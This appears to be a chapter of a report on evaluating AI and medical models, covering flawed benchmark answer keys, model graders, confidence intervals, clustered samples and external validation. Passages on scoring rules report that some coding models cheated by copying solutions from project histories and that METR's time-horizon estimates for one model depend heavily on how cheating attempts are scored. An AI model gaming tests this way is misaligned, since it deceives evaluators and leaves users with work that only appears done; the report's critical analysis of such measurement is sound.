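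Hu and colleagues applied the test to a model they had trained to outline lung nodules, using 124 images and four radiologists. The average Dice coefficient was 0.76 between radiologists and 0.69 between the model and the radiologists. The difference of 0.07 had a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.09, so the model failed the test. The images included only nodules on which all four radiologists' outlines overlapped, so the test left out cases where they disagreed about whether a nodule was there.

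In *Generalized Statistical Testing of Interchangeability in Performance Between an AI Segmentation Device* (2026), Hu, Sahiner and colleagues extend the test to other measures of disagreement. Their main example is the Hausdorff distance, roughly the largest gap between two outlines. A thin spike on an otherwise good outline hardly changes the overlap but greatly increases this distance. They simulated panels of 2 to 9 readers and sets of 100 to 500 images. When the simulated model and readers made the same kinds of error, the test wrongly reported a difference about 5% of the time in most settings, as intended. When they made different kinds of error, the test usually detected this. It mostly failed when the difference was tiny, such as 0.01 on the Dice scale, and sometimes one measure revealed a difference that the other missed.

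The method removes an arbitrary cutoff, but a pass is weaker evidence than it sounds. An interval that includes zero shows only that the study found no difference, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and a small study will often find none. A stricter version would set the largest acceptable difference in advance and require the whole interval to fall below it. A model can also easily match careless experts who disagree widely with each other, and if all the experts leave out the faint edge of a tumour, a model that does the same will pass. The calculation also treats the panel of experts as fixed, so the result applies only to those experts.

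### Answer keys that were wrong

Benchmarks for language models often have an answer key. Several audits in 2026 found many errors in the keys to some of the best-known benchmarks, so a key is not necessarily more reliable than a panel's opinion.

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair software. It uses bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the changes that human programmers made in response. The model gets the report and the old code. Its new code must pass one set of tests that failed before the human's repair and another set that checks that nothing else has broken. These tests, which the model can't see, are the reference standard. Programmers wrote them to check one particular repair, but other repairs may be just as good.

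OpenAI tried to remove the faulty problems in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 of those 500 problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported.

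They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict and rejected working code because it differed from the original in some detail. For one task, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a model that solved the problem using another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't mention. One description, for example, reported a single bug in a mathematical function, but the human programmer had fixed three at once and the tests checked all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

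OpenAI found faults in 59% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, but it audited only problems that a strong model tended to fail. Tests that reject correct answers cause failures, so the 59% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer in the key, and that a model answers 90% of the other 900 correctly. The model fails 190 questions, made up of 90 sound ones and the 100 with a faulty key. An audit of these failures would find an error rate of 53%, when the rate for the whole benchmark is 10%. The audited rate rises with the model's ability even though the benchmark hasn't changed. If the model answered 99% of the sound questions correctly, the audit would find an error rate of 92%.

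In SWE-bench Verified, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are faulty. The true number may be higher, because the 362 unaudited problems may also contain faults. Their tests are less likely to be too strict, since o3 usually passed them, but could easily be too lenient. When a lenient test accepts an incomplete repair, the model passes and nobody rechecks the problem. An audit of failures therefore finds mostly the errors that lowered the model's score, and correcting only those errors can only raise it. As a model developer, OpenAI has an interest in that result, although it published examples that anyone can check.

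The faults still matter when comparing the best models. If 16% of the problems are close to impossible, a model could reach about 84% by solving all the rest, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Differences between scores near that level might reflect luck in guessing what the hidden tests require. They might also reflect memory, since OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

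OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

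These figures are easier to interpret than the 59.4% because OpenAI expressed them as shares of the whole benchmark. But they are accurate only if the 445 unflagged tasks are sound. If 5% of those were broken too, the engineers' figure would rise to about 37%. The two reviews also weren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis after forming a first opinion.

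This audit also looked for lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. The best model had passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587, but only 482 to 531 tasks were sound, depending on the review. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Lenient tests may have let it pass some of these with incomplete work, and it may have passed others by correctly guessing an unstated requirement.

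Mathematics has fewer ambiguities of this kind, but its answer keys can be wrong too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software compares that answer with the key. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It said it believed most of the flags were correct but would wait for people to check them before publishing corrected scores.

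A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of problems, or 147 of the original 350. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the first three tiers of difficulty. In Tier 4, the hardest, it corrected 12 and removed 7. The 42% is a share of the entire benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. The problems take specialists hours or days to solve, which probably explains why the original checks missed so many errors.

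Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announces the new version and says it shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. Some of any difference between the two versions' scores must come from corrections to the answer key, since a model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong key got no credit in the first version and full credit in the second.

Models helped to find the errors in both SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, and they make it practical to check hundreds of difficult problems. But a model can't be relied on to flag an error that it would make itself. If the answer key contains a mistake that the model also makes, the review may miss it, and the model will then score a point for a wrong answer. Human checks of the flagged problems catch false alarms, but to find shared mistakes, people would also have to check a random sample of the problems that no model flagged.

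### Rubrics and model graders

An answer key works only if the answer is short or software can test it. A reply to a worried patient can be good or bad in many ways, so testers use a grader. To make grading more consistent, they often write a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should or shouldn't contain.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies. Each criterion applies to a particular conversation and is worth between −10 and 10 points. Suppose a reply earns 10 points for telling the user to seek emergency care and 5 for asking when the symptoms began, and loses 6 for giving a wrong dose. A reply that recommends emergency care but gives the wrong dose gets 4 of the 15 available points, or 27%. The rubric makes the physicians' values explicit, including the judgement that giving a wrong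 dose should lower the score by about as much as asking about symptoms raises it.

Physicians can't read thousands of replies for every new model, so HealthBench uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to decide whether a reply meets each rubric criterion. This makes the grader part of the reference standard, along with the rubric, so the testers have to validate it as they would any other model. They have physicians judge a sample of the same replies and measure how well the grader agrees with them.

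The percentage of matching judgements is a poor measure of agreement. If replies meet 80% of the criteria, a useless grader that always answers "met" will agree with the physicians 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The useless grader has a kappa of zero, because chance alone would produce its 80%. HealthBench uses a different correction, macro F1, which averages one score for detecting criteria that the reply met and another for detecting those it didn't. The useless grader scores 0.89 on the first and zero on the second, so its average is 0.44. HealthBench also scored the physicians against one another this way, and GPT-4.1 scored above the average physician in five of the seven themes. That is good evidence that it can replace a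 typical physician for this task, but the physicians' disagreements limit what "correct" can mean here.

A grader that is accurate on average can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose it credits 90% of the criteria that a reply meets and wrongly credits 5% of those it doesn't. A reply that meets every criterion would score 90%, and all differences between models would shrink by 15%, but their order would stay the same. Now suppose model A's style leads the grader to wrongly credit 15% of A's unmet criteria, but still only 5% of B's. If A meets 70% of the criteria and B 72%, A scores 67.5% and B 66.2%. Testers should therefore measure agreement with experts separately for each model they compare, particularly when the grader and one of the models come from the same developer and may share errors.

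Researchers check model graders against human graders, so the human graders' reliability matters too. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed how researchers use people to evaluate long generated texts. They read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in full, and used a language model to analyse over 1,500 more. Only about half of the papers included the guidelines given to the human graders or justified the choice of qualities to be graded. Very few reported statistical confidence or calculated in advance how many judgements they needed. The reviewers gave credit for any information, however vague, so actual reporting may be worse.

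Mei and colleagues also found consistent judgement hard in their own work. After training three assistants, they had them all label the same five papers and compared the labels with those of the lead authors. On yes-or-no questions, the labels agreed 81% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.51, which implies that chance would have produced about 61% agreement. These questions were mostly factual, such as whether a paper gave the number of graders. Judgements about whether an essay is persuasive or an explanation is clear would presumably vary more.

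However, researchers are relying less on human evaluation. By Mei and colleagues' counts, the share of conference papers on generating long text that used it fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, while the use of model graders seems to have grown. A language model sorted these papers, so the percentages are approximate.

Even in mathematics, expert grading leaves some uncertainty. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which AI systems wrote whole proofs and paid experts graded them over two days at Harvard. The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, much as a journal might accept a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. The graders may also have missed errors in two days, since reviewing an ordinary proof for a journal often takes half a year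 or more.

### Questions without a right answer

Some questions have no right answer that experts could supply. Sensible people could disagree about whether a local environmental measure is worth a higher tax. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrow a method from economists who survey people about the value of things nobody sells, such as clean rivers. They can't check the answers against a market price, so they check whether the answers vary with the factors that should affect them. For example, fewer people should support a policy as its cost rises.

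Researchers gave six language models the text of a published survey about water quality and asked each to advise a household on how to vote. They varied the improvement, the region, the annual tax and the household's income, and collected 16,200 votes. In the first round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 cases, even when a household earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year for five years. Yet when they asked it in another test for the most a household should pay, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. Because these answers conflict, a reader can tell without an answer key that the advice is unreliable.

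The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, passed all the consistency tests that Alexander and Kling could score. They almost never voted yes at $3,000, but the values implied by their votes were about four and six times as high as those of the people in the original survey. This doesn't prove the models wrong, because the human figures aren't an answer key either, but it would worry anyone planning to use the models in place of survey respondents. A model could also pass by following a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income. Passing consistency tests therefore doesn't show that a model's advice is good, though failing them can show that it is bad.

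### Scoring rules

Testers who have the right answers still need rules for comparing them with the model's output. For a device that marks polyps, they have to decide how closely a mark must match the polyp's true outline. The FDA lists several options, such as requiring the mark to overlap with the outline or requiring the mark's centre to lie inside it. A mark that touches only the edge of a polyp passes under the first rule and fails under the second. The FDA asks makers to fix the scoring process before the study begins, because they could otherwise choose whichever rule gave the best result.

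Frontier models may also cheat by satisfying the scorer without doing the task, for instance by looking up the expected output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The copied code would pass the tests, so scoring based only on the tests would count it as a success.

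The way an evaluator scores cheating can change a result by a factor of more than 23. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all based on the same attempts at the same tasks. The time horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

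The gap is so large partly because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, reclassifying a modest number of attempts can move that crossing a long way. METR did not consider the figures robust, and had said in May that its tasks were unsuitable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

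For a customer who wants finished work, cheating is a failure, so 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures, though it may understate what the model could do without cheating. Leaving out the attempts with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If it cheats mainly on tasks that it can't otherwise solve, leaving them out removes its likely failures and inflates the result, much as a diagnostic model looks better when it can reject difficult scans. Counting cheating as success measures the model's ability to satisfy the scorer by any means. This may interest someone studying the risks of such behaviour, but it is not evidence that the model can do 270 hours of human work.

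## How many cases are enough

Even with representative cases and correct answers, a test score depends partly on luck, because another sample from the same population would give a somewhat different score. Testers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they repeated the whole study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

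### Intervals for a proportion

When a score is a share of correct answers, the usual calculation starts with the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's score and the true value. If a model gets a share p̂ of n independent cases right:

SE = √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

95% interval = p̂ ± 1.96 × SE

GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has 198 questions. If a model answers 90% of them correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 4 points, from 86% to 94%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions, and narrowing it to plus or minus 1 point would take about 3,460.

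Many reported differences are smaller than the standard error of the measurement. Epoch AI measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.6 points, while Google had reported 86.4%. The 1.6-point gap is less than one standard error, so it gives no reason to think that Google exaggerated.

The sample size for estimating sensitivity is the number of diseased cases, not the total number of patients. A study of 1,000 people in a screening programme with 1% prevalence has only about ten diseased patients. If the model finds nine of them, its observed sensitivity is 90%, but the true value could plausibly be from 60% to 98%.

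That last interval comes from a different formula, because the usual one is unreliable for small samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual formula for language-model benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that it understates the uncertainty in results from small benchmarks. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is modest, but the formula fails completely for a model that gets every question right on a 20-question test, giving an interval of 100% plus or minus zero.

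Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval includes every p within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of the observed score. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. For a score of 90% on 198 questions, it runs from about 85% to 93%, and the choice of formula matters little at that sample size.

When two models answer the same questions, testers can compare them more precisely by looking at the questions on which they differ. Suppose model A answers 178 of 198 questions correctly and model B answers 168. Treating the scores as separate samples puts A's lead between −1.5 and 11.6 points, which doesn't rule out a tie. If testers also know that A alone was right on 14 questions and B alone on 4, they can narrow the interval to between 0.9 and 9.2 points. This comparison is more precise because it cancels out the luck of drawing easy or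 hard questions, which affects both models. Readers can't calculate the narrower interval from the two scores alone. Miller recommends that reports also give the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

### When the test finds no failures

Safety claims are often about rare failures, and a test may not find any. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

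(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A developer who claims a failure rate under 1% needs about 300 cases without a failure, and a claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000. Each failure raises the number:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Cases needed to claim under 1% | Cases needed to claim under 0.1% |
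|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |

A test of exactly 300 cases with no failures allowed will often reject a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the claimed limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures gives such a model a better chance. The developer has to fix the number of cases and the allowed failures in advance, because adding cases until the bound looks acceptable reduces the actual confidence level below 95%.

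These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Three thousand rewordings of ten dangerous requests are much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate requests, since a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others.

### Cases that come in groups

Patients from the same hospital share scanners, staff and local patterns of disease, so a model's results on them tend to be alike. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect. If each group contributes m cases, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same group:

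design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of cases = actual number / design effect

Suppose testers collect 1,000 cases from 10 hospitals, 100 from each, and the correlation between cases from the same hospital is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 cases carry as much information as about 168 independent ones. A score of 90% then has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 4.5 points instead of 1.9.

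Collecting more patients at the same hospitals hardly helps. With 1,000 patients from each of the 10 hospitals, the effective number of cases rises only from 168 to 196, and it can never exceed 10/0.05 = 200. If the testers instead took 10 patients from each of 100 hospitals, the effective number would be about 690 with the original total of 1,000 cases. Even then, the interval would describe average performance across hospitals, and the prediction interval for one new hospital would be wider.

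Benchmarks have groups too. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may translate one question into ten languages. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an allowance for such groups:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Standard error allowing for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
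| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (translated mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 original questions | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Effective sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error, so DROP's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The loss is small for RACE-H, so testers have to measure it on each benchmark.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well the design effect predicts real results. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which generates versions of a school mathematics problem from a template by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded a small mathematics model's score. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 versions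 of each. The ordinary confidence interval was about as wide in both cases, so with 10 templates it contained the true score only about half the time.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects were as informative as about 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. The simple design effect gives a lower figure, about 23, because it assumes an unlimited supply of projects. Only seven projects had the 20 tasks needed for this design, and choosing two from seven introduces less sampling variation than choosing two from thousands.

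Testers can't always estimate ρ from their own results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of roughly 50 groups for the standard correction, which tends to produce intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer. When Qiu calculated intervals by resampling whole projects, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ.

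Qiu used the scores of 10 earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict the extra uncertainty for a typical new system. With two or more projects, the predictions were accurate to within about 3%, and predictions from only three earlier systems were nearly as accurate. But the correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems, so the estimate is safer for planning a test than for describing a particular system's result.

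### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

These formulas describe uncertainty about a wider set of questions, but sometimes testers care only about the questions in the benchmark. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as NIST AI 800-3. The report defines benchmark accuracy as expected performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as expected performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set.

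The best estimate of both is often the same average, but the intervals differ. A language model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so each question has a probability of success. Let W be the average variance between attempts at the same question, and B the variance of those probabilities between questions. With n independent questions and K attempts at each, the squared standard errors are:

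benchmark accuracy: W / (n × K)

generalized accuracy: B / n + W / (n × K)

The term B/n reflects chance in which questions were included in the benchmark. It can be ignored if those are the only questions of interest, but repeated attempts at the same questions cannot remove it from a claim about other questions.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always solves 160 of them and solves each of the other 40 half the time. Its expected score is 90%, with W = 0.05 and B = 0.04. The 95% intervals are then:

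| Attempts at each question | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±4.2 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 point | ±2.9 points |
| Unlimited | zero | ±2.8 points |

The usual formula gives 4.2 points for a single attempt, which is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. To calculate the narrower interval, testers need at least two attempts at each question, because they can't separate W from B with only one.

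Whether one model beats another can depend on the choice. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The evidence could then support "Model A did better on GPQA Diamond" well, but not "model A is better at questions of this kind." A company that always gives its product the same checklist may only need the first claim, but a buyer usually wants the second.

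### The mixed model

To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method that other sciences have long used but AI evaluators rarely do. In a simple version, the probability p that a language model answers a question correctly depends on the model's capability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = capability − difficulty

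The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, while p stays between 0 and 1. Capability is a "fixed effect", a separate number for each language model. Difficulty is a "random effect", which the GLMM treats as a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. The model is called "mixed" because it has both kinds of effect.

A language model with a capability of 2.2 has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty zero, 50% for one of difficulty 2.2 and 99% for one of difficulty −2.2. Generalized accuracy is the average of these chances over the whole distribution of difficulties. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.2, the average is about 78%, well below the 90% for a question of average difficulty, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

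Analysts have to decide which effects to treat as random. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), researchers asked several language models a series of yes-or-no questions about each of 200 scientific papers. Their generalised linear mixed model treated the papers as a random sample and gave each question a fixed effect. That suits a claim about how the language models would answer the same questions on other papers, but not a claim about how they would answer new questions.

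The simple version makes several assumptions:

- The questions are a random sample from the wider set.
- Their difficulties follow a normal distribution. A benchmark with a cluster of trivial questions and a cluster of impossible ones would break this.
- A question that is hard for one language model is equally hard for the others, apart from their overall capability. If one developer has trained its model heavily on chemistry, chemistry questions will be easier for that model alone.
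- Repeated attempts at a question are independent once its difficulty is known.

An analyst can relax some of these assumptions, for example by adding an effect for each subject or source. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that paired comparisons, like the one between models A and B above, are a special case of a related random-effects model. Under a further assumption, it shows the same for corrections for grouped questions. Random-effects models of this kind therefore extend the simpler methods to many language models at once.

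Keller and colleagues applied the GLMM to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). On GPQA Diamond, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the plain average. Its intervals were narrower than those from averaging repeated attempts, which were narrower than those from the usual formula. NIST's condition is that the GLMM must be "well specified". The extra precision depends on the GLMM's extra assumptions, so its intervals may be too narrow if those assumptions are badly wrong.

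The GLMM also estimates how hard each question was. Chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, but the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to difficulty for the models. NIST notes that different questions may be hard for people and language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, balancing a benchmark by the writers' labels may not balance it for the models.

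### Questions that nobody sampled

Generalized accuracy depends on the assumption that the questions are a random sample. Miller acknowledges that this assumption is artificial and asks readers to suppose that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" larger set. Few benchmark builders sample at random, and some keep only the questions that current models fail. BIG-Bench Hard, for instance, consists of tasks chosen because earlier language models did badly on them.

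Suppose a model would answer 90% of a pool of 10,000 questions correctly, but a benchmark builder keeps only the 500 hardest, on which the model scores 40%. The usual 95% interval, about 36% to 44%, does not estimate the model's accuracy on the whole pool. Adding another 500 questions by the same method would narrow the interval around a value that is still wrong for the pool.

Weighting can repair a sample only if every kind of question had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the builder had kept every hard question and a random one in ten of the easy ones, testers could count each easy question ten times, just as they can reweight patients whom doctors chose at random for biopsy. They cannot do this if the sample contains no easy questions. Qiu describes the same limit for a sample of 40 SWE-bench tasks that all come from one project. Only three of the 12 projects have at least 40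 tasks, so tasks from the other nine have no chance of selection, and no weighting can make the sample give an unbiased estimate of the score on all 500 tasks.

A GLMM doesn't solve this problem. It estimates the spread of difficulty from the questions in the benchmark, so the "wider set" it describes consists of more questions like those. NIST says GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions. These checks could reveal that the difficulties aren't normally distributed, but a good fit to the retained questions can't show what the builder threw away.

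Generalized accuracy is meaningful if the wider set is defined as all the questions that the same people would have written and kept under the same rules. It could then predict the score on a second edition of the benchmark, but few users care about that set of questions. A lawyer deciding whether to use a model wants to know about the questions that come up in legal work, and how often each kind does. For a claim about those questions, an interval from a hand-picked benchmark covers only part of the uncertainty, and the part it leaves out may be larger.

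The assumption is much safer when testers draw questions at random, for instance from a product's logs or from a program that generates problems.

### Accuracy and consistency

Two models can have the same accuracy but behave very differently when they repeat a task. Suppose model A always solves the same 80% of questions and always fails the rest, while model B has an 80% chance of solving each question on each independent attempt. The probability that B solves a given question in all five of five attempts is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

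| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Questions solved at least once in five attempts | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Questions solved in all five attempts | 80% | 33% |
| Standard error of generalized accuracy, 100 questions, one attempt each | 4 points | 4 points |
| The same with 100 attempts each | 4 points | 0.4 points |

Testers need more than one attempt at each question to tell the two models apart. Repeated attempts show that all of A's variance is between questions, while all of B's is between attempts at the same question.

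NIST's variance decomposition shows a milder version of this contrast in real data. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which involves answering questions about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. NIST reports that the models' performance varied more between questions on the penguin task, while on the logic task they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

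Whether A or B is better depends on the use. If people can identify the 20% of questions that A fails, they can handle those themselves. With B, they can ask each question five times and take the majority answer, which would be right 94% of the time. Doing the same with A would leave it at 80%. But a majority vote doesn't help if the model acts on its first answer, for example by issuing a refund or deleting a file.

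Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, so the results predate GPT-6 Astra. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because of known errors.

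Each agent attempted every task five times. If p̂ is its success rate on a task, its outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of:

(2p̂ − 1)²

A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves half the time scores 0. If the success rates were known exactly, model A in the example would score 1 and model B 0.36. Estimating the rates from five attempts makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are, because an agent will sometimes succeed or fail five times in a row by chance. Model B would score about 0.49 on average, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score about 0.2 instead of 0.

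Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the latest ones hadn't reliably improved on both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever they could. Much of the remaining variation may therefore come from how servers carry out the calculations, although reasoning models kept their default settings. An agent running at a higher temperature could be even less consistent. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order.

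Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Another possible reason is that the formula also rewards consistent failure. An agent that solves every task 10% of the time scores 0.64, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0, although the second is far more useful. Consistency needs to be read alongside accuracy. The τ-bench results are also imprecise, since an accuracy of 80% on 26 tasks can have an interval of about plus or minus 15 points.

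Rewording the same instruction also affected some agents more than others, and some did noticeably worse on GAIA. Repeating one fixed prompt can't reveal this, so an interval calculated from such repeats leaves out variation that users will encounter.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers urged NIST to make repeated attempts a basic requirement in its draft guidance on benchmark testing. The draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also want testers to report how results vary on each task as well as the average. Five attempts per task can show whether an agent is broadly consistent across many tasks, but they provide little assurance about any one of them. If an agent succeeds five times out of five, its failure rate on that task could still be as high as 45%, since an agent that fails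 that often would pass all five attempts about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the rule of three, a company needs about 300 attempts without a failure on a particular task, such as issuing a refund, to claim a failure rate under 1% on that task.

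## External test datasets

A confidence interval from one hospital's patients accounts for chance in which patients the testers sampled, but not for differences at other hospitals, such as older patients, another brand of scanner or doctors who order tests earlier. Testers need an external test dataset to learn how those differences affect the model's performance.

### Three kinds of external test

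| Kind of validation | Where the cases come from | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same hospitals at a later time | The model still works there after ordinary changes in patients, staff and equipment |
| Geographical | Other hospitals, regions or countries, with the same kind of patient | The model works in places like the ones tested |
| Domain | A different setting or kind of patient, such as general practice instead of hospital, or children instead of adults | The model works for that new use |

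Success in one of these tests doesn't guarantee success in another. Researchers developed the Wells score on hospital outpatients to estimate the risk of a blood clot in a deep vein. About 3% of the patients it rated "low risk" had a clot. When other researchers tried it in general practice, where doctors see a different selection of patients, the figure was 12%, as Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) recount in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*. At that rate, a "low risk" rating can't safely rule out a clot.

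Holding back part of the data for internal validation leaves fewer cases for building the model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) recommends internal-external cross-validation instead when developers have data from several hospitals or regions. They build a model on all the regions but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this until each has been left out once. They then build the final model on all the data. The developers of a British model for predicting deterioration in Covid-19 patients used this method with 74,944 patients from nine regions. The AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77, which is good evidence that the model would work in other parts of Britain at that time, but weak evidence about other countries.

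The external data must also differ from the development data for the test to be demanding. If two teaching hospitals in one city have similar patients and the same scanners, a good result at the second shows mainly that the first result was reproducible. Collins and colleagues distinguish reproducibility from transportability, meaning good performance in a population unlike the original one.

### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

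*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a well-known example of a misleading internal result. Its neural networks are now outdated, but current models can fail in the same way. Zech and colleagues trained the models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later studied chest drains in the same public NIH collection. For the external test, Zech and colleagues used 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's network.

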